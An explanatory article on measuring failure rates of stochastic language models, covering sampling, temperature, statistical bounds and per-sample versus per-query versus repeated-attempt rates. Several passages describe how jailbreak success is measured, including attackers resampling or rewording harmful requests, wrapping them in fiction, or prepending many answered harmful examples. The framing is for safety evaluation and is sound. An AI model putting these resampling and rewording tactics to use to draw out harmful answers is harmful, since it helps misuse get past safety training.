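# Per-sample, per-query and repeated-attempt failure rates of stochastic generative models

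## Random outputs and how failures are counted

A stochastic generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other material by drawing it at random from a probability distribution. The most familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because every output is a new draw, the same question can get a correct answer once and a wrong or dangerous one the next time, even if nothing else has changed. A failure rate for such a model is a probability, which testers estimate by collecting outputs and counting the bad ones. What the resulting percentage measures depends on whether they vary the questions, repeat one question many times, or do some of both.

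Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even very rare bad outputs will turn up somewhere, because people query language models billions of times a day.

### Drawing an output one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for non-specialists, put the usual length of that list at tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a score (a "logit", written l) for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

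P(token i) = exp(l_i / T) / Σ_j exp(l_j / T)

T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The decoder, another piece of software, then picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats, with the model scoring the vocabulary again for the longer text each time, until the decoder picks an end marker or the output reaches its maximum length.

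The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The total probability of a bad output is the sum of the probabilities of every possible bad output, but testers have to estimate it by sampling because there are far too many outputs to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible 20-token continuations.

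(Some language models work differently. Diffusion models, for instance, can generate a whole text at once, as Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, note. The statistics below only require a system that takes in a query and returns a random output.)

Temperature has a large effect on rare events. At T = 1 the softmax uses the scores as they are, while a lower T shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, a good one with probability 0.999 and a bad one with probability 0.001. Lowering T from 1 to 0.7 raises the odds to the power 1/0.7, from 999 to 1 to roughly 19,000 to 1, which makes the bad token about nineteen times rarer without retraining the model. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled one fixed prompt repeatedly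 and saw a difference in this direction, with no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. Four events on one prompt are too few to estimate the size of the effect in general.

Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token at every step. It is the limit of the formula as T goes to zero, so engineers also call it "temperature zero". This removes the random draw, but in practice the output for the same prompt can still vary. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a server processed one fixed prompt greedily, first alone, then in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and finally in a batch of 128 mixed prompts. The output from the batch of eight first differed from the solo output at token 58, while the larger batches reproduced the solo output. The experiment shows that such differences can occur but doesn't estimate how often. Rounding errors in the arithmetic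 can change which token ranks highest when two scores are close. In the experiments of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), greedy results varied with the type and number of graphics processors and with the batch size, though the variation nearly vanished at 32-bit precision.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed that searching for the most probable text can produce repetitive loops. In one of their examples, GPT-2 Large repeats the name of a Mexican university over and over. Plain random sampling produced incoherent text, which they attributed to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together are sampled fairly often.

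Truncated sampling cuts off that tail before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens (this k is unrelated to the number of attempts, also called k later). Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen cutoff. Both methods then divide the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to one again. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives a harmless example in which the Chinese word for "fox" had a more than 16% chance of following the English words "the quick brown". With a cutoff of 0.7, only "fox", "dog" and "cube" remained, with rescaled probabilities of 0.499, 0.287 and 0.213, so the Chinese word could no longer appear.

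Truncation can make a failure impossible, but it can also make one more likely, because a bad token that survives the cut gains probability when the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities. A failure rate therefore applies to a model together with its decoding settings, and a rate measured with greedy decoding may be a poor guide to a product that samples. Most products do sample. Longjohn and colleagues describe random generation as the typical way to deploy these models, and the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) counts temperature sampling among the most common decoding methods. Fixing the seed of the random number generator doesn't help much, because it lets an engineer replay one draw under matched conditions, but users will get other draws.

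### Which query arrives, and which output comes back

Whether a stochastic model fails can depend on both the query it receives and the output the decoder samples for that query. Users choose the queries, but to a tester they are random draws from a large and mostly unknown distribution. Angell and colleagues treat queries and outputs as two separate axes of safety evaluation and argue that existing work has concentrated on queries, with only one or a few outputs for each.

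A query x is the full input to the model, including any hidden instructions from the operator (the "system prompt") and earlier turns of the conversation. A sample is one output the model draws for a query. The failure probability p(x) is the chance that one sample for x is a failure.

Suppose a chatbot is asked "How many days does February 2028 have?" and, in the long run, gives the correct answer, 29, in 997 of every 1,000 draws and answers 28 in the other three. Then p(x) = 0.003 for this query. For the same chatbot, p(x) might be too small to measure for "What is two plus two?" and 0.4 for an obscure question about tax law. Angell and colleagues call this quantity query risk, and Longjohn and colleagues write it as θ.

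A tester who draws one output per query sees only a pass or a fail, not p(x), and can miss queries that fail rarely. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 313 harmful requests, none of which used trick wording to get around the model's training. The model gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when they took one greedy output for each, and gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% when they drew 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1.0. By the standard of the judge they used, p(x) was therefore small but not zero for most of these requests.

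### Judges, trials and held-out tests

That judge is part of the definition. A judge is whatever labels an output as a failure (1) or not (0). Nazeri and colleagues list three sorts: a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, and a human moderator. Angell and colleagues used a classifier that scores harmfulness at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted an output as harmful from 0.75 upwards. Had they put the line at 0.5, every p(x) would have stayed the same or gone up, with no change in the model. If b(y) is the judge's label for output y, the full definition reads

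p(x) = P( b(y) = 1, given query x ).

Once the judge has labelled each output as a failure or not, a test is a string of zeros and ones, and the theory of coin flips applies if the trials are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that every trial has the same chance of failure before anyone looks at it. "Independent" means that the outcome of one trial carries no information about the next. Repeated samples of one fixed query satisfy both conditions, provided the tester starts a new conversation each time and the provider doesn't change the model partway through. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with control policies rather than language models, describes the same precaution for simulators, where everything is reset to a fresh random state before each episode so that nothing carries over. Single samples of separately drawn queries also satisfy the conditions,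 but several samples of each of several queries do not and need separate treatment.

The test must also be held out, meaning that nobody used it to build or adjust the system. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes this as a game in which a learner commits to a finished system before a verifier draws the test examples. If the developers look at the failures, patch them and run the same test again, a clean second result shows very little about how often the system fails on new examples, because they have fitted it to the old ones.

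A held-out test lets a tester state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most u. The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers followed it honestly, at most one in twenty would publish a bound below the true rate. The bound applies only to new trials from the same source as the test. It also assumes that the trials are independent, which Langford calls the one assumption in his model that nobody can verify. In his example of rain forecasting, independence holds reasonably well for days far apart and less well for neighbouring days.

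### When the test finds no failures

For a well-trained model the most common awkward result is zero. Suppose the true failure rate is u. One test passes with probability 1 − u, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − u)^n. The larger u is, the less plausible a clean run becomes. The bound is the value of u at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

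For small u, ln(1 − u) is very nearly −u, which gives

u ≈ 3/n.

If a tester sees no failures in n independent samples, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for n > 30 to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The exact limit, u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is slightly smaller. It is 9.5% instead of 10% at n = 30, and almost exactly 0.03% at n = 10,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

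The formula can also be used in planning, to find how many tests a given bound requires. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) considers a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, a rate of 31% is ruled out at 90% confidence. A bound that loose needs few tests, but a bound of one in a thousand takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and a bound of one in a million takes three million.

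Zero failures in 10,000 tests gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, which is not an estimate of the rate itself. A model that never fails would always produce this result, and a model with a true rate of 0.01% would produce it about 37% of the time.

When the test did find failures, the exact 95% binomial interval of Clopper and Pearson (1934) gives a range for the failure rate. Its lower end is the rate at which the test would have a 2.5% chance of finding at least that many failures, and its upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of finding at most that many. For three wrong answers in 1,000 actual draws of the February question, the interval runs from about 0.06% to about 0.87%.

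Because this interval splits its 5% between two ends, its upper limit after n trials with no failures is about 3.7/n rather than 3/n. Nazeri and colleagues use this two-sided version. Published bounds can therefore differ by a factor of about 1.2 just because some are one-sided and others two-sided. The textbook interval, the average plus or minus two standard errors, is much worse here. With zero failures, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval has no width and seems to prove that the model never fails. Langford singles this out as the dangerous kind of error because it is optimistic.

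### Notation

The same few letters recur from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p(x) | failure probability of query x |
| m | number of test queries, when the tester samples each one repeatedly |
| r | number of samples of each of those m queries |
| n | number of tests with one sample each |
| k | number of attempts at one query |
| N | number of queries that users send after deployment |

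If a judge finds no failures in a test of 10,000 outputs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03%. But the tester may have sent 10,000 different queries once each, one query 10,000 times, or 100 queries 100 times each. The formula gives the same number in all three cases, so we can't tell from the bound alone what the 0.03% is a percentage of.

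## Three rates: per sample, per query, at least once in k attempts

Testers can draw different conclusions from 10,000 passes in a row, depending on how many different queries they sent. If they sent 10,000 different queries, they have an upper bound of 0.03% on the model's average failure rate across the queries that users send. If they sent one query 10,000 times, the bound applies only to that query. If they sent 100 queries 100 times each, 0.03% isn't a valid bound on either rate, because the model may fail on queries too rare to turn up among the hundred.

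### Definitions

All three rates are calculated from the failure probability p(x), which varies from query to query. Each rate summarizes these probabilities as a single number in a different way.

The per-sample rate is the average failure probability:

μ = E[ p(x) ]

E is the average over queries, weighted by how common each query is. μ is the chance of a failure when a random user sends one query and gets one output.

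The per-query rate is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a threshold τ, which the tester has to choose:

Q(τ) = P( p(x) > τ )

With τ = 0.1, for example, it counts the queries that fail more than one time in ten.

The at-least-once rate applies to someone who sends the same query k times. One sample passes with probability 1 − p(x), so k independent samples all pass with probability (1 − p(x))^k. Averaging over queries and subtracting from one gives

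F(k) = 1 − E[ (1 − p(x))^k ].

The opposite extreme is the chance that all k samples fail, E[ p(x)^k ]. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this all-k rate for successes, called pass^k, because customer service requires an agent to get things right every time. The older pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k samples. In one procedure, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) apply the all-k idea to attacks, accepting an attack prompt only if the model responds harmfully to all k submissions.

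When a paper reports successes, F(k) is one minus the all-k success rate, because a model that doesn't succeed on all k attempts has failed at least once. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single attempts and completed 47.53% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, so its μ was 33.5% and its F(20) about 52.5%. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, succeeded in 51.70% of single attempts but completed only 10.93% of the tasks on all 20, so its μ was 48.3% and its F(20) about 89.1%. The two models differ by about 15 percentage points in μ and 37 in F(20).

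The probability of a result over k attempts should be calculated for each task before averaging across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn against putting an overall average success rate into the formula for k attempts. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so its average success rate is 35%. Using the overall average gives 1 − 0.65^5, or 88%, as the chance of at least one success in five attempts. Calculating the chance for each kind of task and then averaging gives the correct figure, about 75%. For five successes in five attempts, using the overall average gives 0.5%, but the correct figure is 8.2%.

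To estimate F(k) from data, suppose a tester has r samples of a query and c of them failed. If we pick k of those samples at random, the chance that at least one is a failure is

1 − C(r − c, k) / C(r, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is an unbiased estimate of 1 − (1 − p(x))^k, and its average over the test queries estimates F(k). With 2 failures in 20 samples and k = 5 it comes to about 45%, while putting 2/20 straight into the formula gives 41%. With no failures it is zero for every k up to r, which again doesn't prove that the query never fails.

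### Names that cover several quantities

Authors use different names for these rates. "Per-query" is the most ambiguous term, because it can describe p(x), a property of a single query, or a share of all queries. Angell and colleagues use "per-query harm probabilities" for p(x). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call p(x) the elicitation probability and Q(τ) the behavior frequency. Below, "per-query rate" always means Q(τ), a share of queries.

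"Attack success rate" is just as ambiguous. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a study that reported a rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival attack on the same Llama 2 model. For its own attack, the study's researchers sampled 392 outputs per harmful request (eight at each of 49 decoding settings), and a classifier picked the one that looked most like a success. They sampled one output per request for the rival attack. The first number is therefore roughly an F(392) and the second an F(1). A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 samples, so the comparison can't show which attack is better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also treats single-attempt and multi-attempt rates as different quantities, and recommends reporting both, with the numbers of attempts fixed in advance.

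### Why the per-query rate needs a threshold

When a model samples from its full vocabulary, nearly every query can produce a failure. Defining the per-query rate as the share of queries that can fail at all would be simpler, but it would put the rate near 100% for such a model.

In the softmax formula, exp(l_i / T) is positive for any finite score, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole output is a product of finitely many positive numbers, which is also positive. As long as the judge would flag at least one of the possible outputs as a failure, p(x) is above zero, and this is as true of a question about February as of a question about bombs. (Computers do round extremely small probabilities to zero, so "nearly every" is safer than "every".)

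*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) connects this to training. The penalty for each word in the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model can avoid huge penalties by giving every word at least a little probability.

The resulting failure probabilities can be extremely small. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender with probability about 5 × 10^−12, or once in 200 billion samples. They used importance sampling, a method for estimating probabilities too small to observe directly. Without a threshold, this request would count the same as one that fails half the time.

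Truncated sampling can reduce p(x) to exactly zero. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) notes that greedy decoding is the extreme case of truncation. If we ignore the hardware effects that can change greedy outputs, each query then has one possible output, and p(x) is either 0 or 1. μ, F(k), the all-k rate and Q(τ) for any τ below 1 then all equal the share of queries whose single output is bad. Some of the loose naming probably comes from tests with greedy decoding, where confusing these rates did not change the result.

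The choice of τ depends on what the tester is worried about. Jones and colleagues wanted to find queries that routinely produce a behaviour, and used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 when they studied requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They applied these thresholds to the probability of a revealing keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas, because the probabilities of full outputs were mostly small. For questions with two possible answers, they used 0.5, above which the misaligned answer is more likely than the other.

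For rarer failures, we can choose the threshold τ based on the number of attempts, k. A query with p(x) = 3/k has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in k attempts, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If someone might send a query 10,000 times, a sensible τ is 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

Determining which side of τ a query is on takes many samples. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure probabilities were near zero with few samples per prompt and stabilized only after a moderate number of repeats. We'd expect this when p(x) is small, because most short runs contain no failures.

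### How the rates bound one another

None of these rates determines the others, but each limits what the others can be. Write p for p(x).

**F(1) = μ**

With one attempt, F(1) = 1 − E[1 − p] = E[p].

**F(k) ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k ≤ kμ**

The function (1 − p)^k is convex in p, meaning its graph never bends downwards. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so E[(1 − p)^k] ≥ (1 − μ)^k. Subtracting both sides from one gives the first half. The second half holds because the chance that at least one of k events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

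The middle term is also the chance of at least one failure when somebody sends k fresh random queries once each. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) notes that only the average failure probability matters in this case. Repeating one random query k times is therefore never more likely to produce a failure than sending k new ones, and the two are equally likely to do so when every query has the same p.

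**Q(τ) ≤ μ/τ**

A share Q(τ) of the queries have p above τ, and these contribute at least τ · Q(τ) to the average, μ. So μ ≥ τ · Q(τ), which is Markov's inequality. If μ is 0.1%, for example, at most 1% of queries can fail more than one time in ten.

**F(k) ≥ Q(τ) · (1 − (1 − τ)^k)**

A random query has failure probability p above τ with probability Q(τ), and such a query fails at least once in k attempts with probability at least 1 − (1 − τ)^k. The overall probability of at least one failure in k attempts is therefore at least Q(τ)[1 − (1 − τ)^k], because the remaining queries can only add to it.

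The all-k rate, E[p^k], has similar limits. Since p^k is convex in p and never larger than p, μ^k ≤ E[p^k] ≤ μ. The all-k rate is therefore at most μ, which is at most F(k).

These bounds can be very loose. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests at temperature 0.8 and found by manual inspection that about 42% of the requests had at least one success. If all the requests were equally likely to succeed, an F(100) of 42% would mean a per-sample rate of 0.54%. If 42% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the per-sample rate would be 42%. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 80, so, as the paper warns, its best-of-100 figure doesn't estimate the probability for a single response. With a label for each of the 5,000 answers, one could estimate the per-sample rate directly by counting the harmful ones.

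### Two models with the same per-sample rate

Two chatbots can have the same average failure rate, μ = 0.1%, but different probabilities of failing at least once in 100 attempts at a query, F(100). In chatbot A, every query has a 0.1% chance of failing on each attempt, so F(100) = 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%. In chatbot B, one query in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do. Its F(100) is still 0.1%, because repeating a query never changes the result.

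Whether A or B has the higher per-query rate depends on τ. With τ = 1%, Q(τ) is zero for A and 0.1% for B. With τ = 0.05%, it is 100% for A and still 0.1% for B.

No test with one sample per query can distinguish the two models, however large it is. Each trial fails independently with probability 0.1%, so 10,000 random queries produce about ten failures for either model, and the counts have exactly the same distribution. With 100 queries and 100 samples of each, A again produces about ten failures, but B produces none about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905) and otherwise usually exactly 100. The 0.03% bound is therefore invalid for this design, because B would usually produce no failures even though its true rate is more than three times higher than the bound.

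Which model is worse depends on who is using it.

Ordinary users mostly send a query once, and a million such queries lead to about 1,000 failures with either model. A's failures can affect any user, and asking again nearly always helps. B's failures all fall on the people who need one of the bad queries, and they won't get a good answer however often they ask. Users who can recognise a bad answer are therefore better off with A.

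An operator who can patch individual queries should prefer B. When a user reports a failure with B, engineers can reproduce it on the first try, block the query or retrain the model on it, and check that the fix worked. With A, they would need 1,000 tries on average to see the failure again, and blocking that query would achieve almost nothing because every other query is equally likely to fail. They would have to retrain the whole model, change its decoding settings or filter its outputs. Jones and colleagues hope that forecasts will let developers patch rare failures before deployment, which should be easier the more a model resembles B. B's advantage shrinks if its bad queries rarely recur, because a patch is then useful only if it also fixes queries that nobody has reported.

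An attacker who resamples until something works would much rather face A. If he wants one particular harmful answer, he has a 9.5% chance of getting it from A within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and 95% within 3,000. With B his chance stays at 0.1% if he keeps sending the same query. If he rewords it each time, and each rewording is as good as a new random query, 100 attempts give him a 9.5% chance against B as well. Once he finds a query that works on B, it will work every time, including for anyone he shares it with.

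Real models fall between A and B, and changing the settings can move them. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 samples per request from two Llama 2 chat models, using 100 harmful requests and 49 decoding settings. The average success rate of a single sample stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 samples rose with temperature. The success probability fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. A higher temperature therefore made the models less like B and more like A, and most of this change would not have been visible from μ alone.

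Training can also change one rate while barely affecting another. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, using the same office tasks as Li and colleagues. Single-attempt success rose in all five business areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points. The difference in the chance of at least one success was no longer statistically significant at five attempts and had almost disappeared at 20. They interpret this to mean that the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. The single-attempt failure rate μ fell, while the chance of failing all 20 attempts barely changed.

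### Sampling 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each

Angell and colleagues measured the at-least-once rate for a much larger k. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful questions such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. They put each request 10,000 times to each of five small open models trained to refuse such requests, including Llama-3.1-8B. This produced more than three million samples per model.

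| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second figure is 6 to 60 times the first. Olmo-3-7B has the lowest rate in both columns but the largest relative increase.

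The safety ranking of models also depends on k. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are equally safe on greedy outputs. Angell and colleagues report that Llama at first responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen, but that this changed after 1,000 samples per request. By 10,000 samples, Llama's rate of harmful responses was ten percentage points higher. Their text calls the Llama model Llama-3.2-8B, which must be a misprint, since they tested no model of that name.

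Suppose model C always fails on 1% of queries and never on the rest, while model D fails 0.1% of the time on every query. On a single attempt, D's failure rate is a tenth of C's. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% for both, and after 100 it is 9.5% for D and still 1% for C. How fast F(k) rises depends on how many queries have a small but not negligible p(x), which a test with one output per query can't measure.

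Repetition may not explain all of the increase from 1.6% to 74.0%. The first figure comes from greedy decoding and the second from sampling at temperature 1.0, where the rate for a single sample might differ from 1.6%. The bounds don't narrow that rate much, because an F(10,000) of 74.0% is compatible with any per-sample rate from about 0.013% to 74%.

They are more useful for the per-query rate. Rearranging the last inequality gives Q(τ) ≤ F(k) / (1 − (1 − τ)^k). For Olmo-3-7B, with τ = 0.03% and k = 10,000, this bound is 17.9% / 0.95, or about 19%. So for roughly four fifths of these requests, the probability of a harmful response was at most 0.03%, subject to sampling error.

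I trust the general pattern more than the exact percentages, because even a very small rate of judge errors adds up over 10,000 samples. All the requests were harmful, so the results apply to people trying to misuse a model, not to ordinary traffic. Results from five small open models are also a poor guide to failure rates in today's much larger systems.

### Which rate to use for which decision

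*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports three success rates. It uses the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts to measure capability, the average success rate as the expected result of a single run, and the share solved in all three attempts to measure reliability. Model scores fall by a factor of two to three from the first rate to the last.

Failure rates can be matched to decisions in the same way. The table uses τ = 1% and k = 100 for models A and B.

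| Rate | Decision it serves | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of one query, p(x) | Whether to patch or block that query | 0.1% for every query | 100% for one query in 1,000, otherwise 0% |
| Per-sample rate, μ | Whether the expected number of failures in ordinary use is acceptable | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Per-query rate, Q(τ) | Whether to fix queries one by one, and how much work that would be | 0% | 0.1% |
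| At-least-once rate, F(k) | Whether to release the model to people who may keep retrying, and how many attempts to allow | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| All-k rate, E[p(x)^k] | Whether to rely on retries to fix a bad output | practically 0% | 0.1% |

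## What counts as one query, one sample and one failure

Two teams can test the same chatbot and report very different failure rates without either making a mistake. One team may count a reworded question as a new query, a whole conversation as one sample, or an evasive answer as a failure, while the other does not. Each of these choices can change the rates, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

### Rewording a question

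A query is the exact text the model receives, so a paraphrase is a different query with its own p(x). Angell and colleagues measured the effect of wording on 309 of the StrongREJECT requests. They had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without any trick to get around safety training, and estimated p(x) for every version by importance sampling. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For two of the requests, the table compares the original with the rewording with the highest estimate.

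| Request | Model | Original wording | Highest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10^−12 | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^−7 | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^−7 | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^−7 | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

For Phi-4 and the first request, the probability rose by a factor of 300 million when the question asked for ways to "belittle" someone. (The zero for Qwen2.5-7B only means that the sampling found no harmful answer.)

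The table shows the most harmful of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording has a smaller effect. The highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to be too high. But when Angell and colleagues drew ordinary samples for the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared after fewer samples, and their frequencies agreed with the estimates.

Suppose a tester applies a threshold of τ = 10% to the gender request on Qwen2.5-7B. The original wording's failure probability is below the threshold. If each of the 26 wordings counts as a separate query, at least one in 26, or about 4%, is above the threshold, and the average failure probability is at least 0.14/26, or about 0.5%. If the tester counts the request as one query and judges it by its worst wording, the request is above the threshold and its per-query rate is 100%.

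For ordinary traffic, it makes sense to count wordings separately and sample them as often as users send them. For misuse, the request is the better unit, because an attacker doesn't care which wording works. Attack researchers usually count by request, which they call a goal. A rate per goal is hard to interpret without knowing how many wordings and samples went into it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. One rewords the request up to 25 times, in five separate searches, and succeeded on 64% of goals. The other wraps the request in a science-fiction story, asks once, and succeeded on 32%. When both attacks were allowed up to five answers per goal, rewording fell to 16% and the story rose to 66%. This change also cut rewording from five searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

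### System prompts and earlier turns

A query includes the system prompt and the conversation so far, so a failure rate measured without the system prompt applies to queries that the operator's customers never send.

Earlier text can greatly affect the failure rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also placed twenty examples of harmful questions being answered before each of 50 harmful requests. By one of its judges, the attack success rate on Vicuna rose from 24% to 44%. The rate on Llama 2 stayed at 0%.

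Counting earlier turns as part of the query makes each retry in a conversation a new query. If a user gets a refusal and types "try again", the input now contains the first request, the refusal and the new message, and its p(x) may be higher or lower than before. A hundred retries in one conversation are therefore single samples of a hundred different queries, so the formula for F(k), which needs k independent samples of the same query, doesn't apply to them.

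The definition can also be too strict to use if taken literally. If the system prompt contains today's date, every query counts as new each day. Testers then have to assume the date makes no difference, which they can check by repeating part of the test with several dates.

### A response, a conversation or an agent run

For a simple chatbot, a sample is one response. For a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, the tester must decide whether the judge also reads those steps. Angell and colleagues describe their method for both cases. If a model works out a harmful plan and then refuses to share it, the sample passes when the judge reads only the answer but may fail when the judge also reads the reasoning.

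A whole conversation is harder to sample because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. Angell and colleagues suggest generating the user's messages with a simulator program. The failure rate then depends on the simulator as well as the model. For example, a simulated user who gives up after one refusal will see fewer failures than one who argues.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking many actions in a row, have both a failure rate per step and a failure rate per run. Suppose each step fails with probability s, independently of the others, and a run of L steps fails if any step does. All L steps pass with probability (1 − s)^L, so

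failure rate per run = 1 − (1 − s)^L.

With s = 0.1% and L = 50, the failure rate per run, R, is 4.9%. A tester who knows R can calculate the rate per step as s = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/L). Comparing agents requires knowing how long their runs are, because at the same rate per step, an agent that takes 500 steps fails in 39% of its runs.

Steps in a real run are often not independent. Some tasks are harder than others, so failures cluster in certain runs. In the table, the average failure rate per step is always 0.1% and every run has 50 steps.

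| Where the failures occur | Runs with at least one failed step |
|---|---|
| Every step in every run has a 0.1% chance | 4.9% |
| One run in 10 has a 1% chance per step, the others none | 3.9% |
| One run in 100 has a 10% chance per step, the others none | 1.0% |
| One run in 1,000 fails at every step, the others never | 0.1% |

The rate per run can't exceed L times the average rate per step, or 5% here, however the failures are arranged. So when L · s is small, the formula for independent steps is close to the worst case, and a tester who uses it will rarely underestimate the rate per run by much.

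The formula can greatly overestimate the failure rate per run, though, when one mistake causes others. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 runs go wrong at step 11 and stay wrong through step 50, the last step. Then 400 of the 50,000 steps fail, or 0.8%, and the formula gives a failure rate of 33% per run, although only 1% of runs failed.

To avoid this, the tester can count only the first failure in each run. Let h_t be the chance that step t fails when all earlier steps have passed. The failure rate per run is then exactly

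1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) ⋯ (1 − h_L),

whether or not the steps are independent. In the example, h_11 is 1% and the others are zero, which gives the correct 1%.

None of these conversions works if only the final result counts, because an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. A run with three failed steps can still succeed, so the failure rate per run can be lower than the rate per step. The tester then has to sample whole runs and judge their final results.

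### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

Greedy outputs for the same prompt can vary a great deal. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 gave 80 different outputs, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

The data came from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, whose explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* begins with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because 0.1 is rounded away when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1.

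Thinking Machines Lab argues that differences between repeated runs do not come from the order in which a graphics processor's parallel cores finish, though engineers often blame that order because it can change each time. The lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got results identical to the last bit. The calculations a language model uses to produce an answer normally avoid operations whose result depends on which core finishes first.

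The main cause is variation in the load from other users. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. For small batches, the software may split a long sum among several cores to keep them all occupied, while for large ones it may compute the whole sum on one core. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, which occasionally changes which token gets the highest score. After that, two runs of the same query can diverge completely.

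If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. A single user can't control what other requests the server receives, so to that user the output is random. Thinking Machines Lab notes that servers with ordinary processors have the same problem. Adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fixes it, but can slow the server down.

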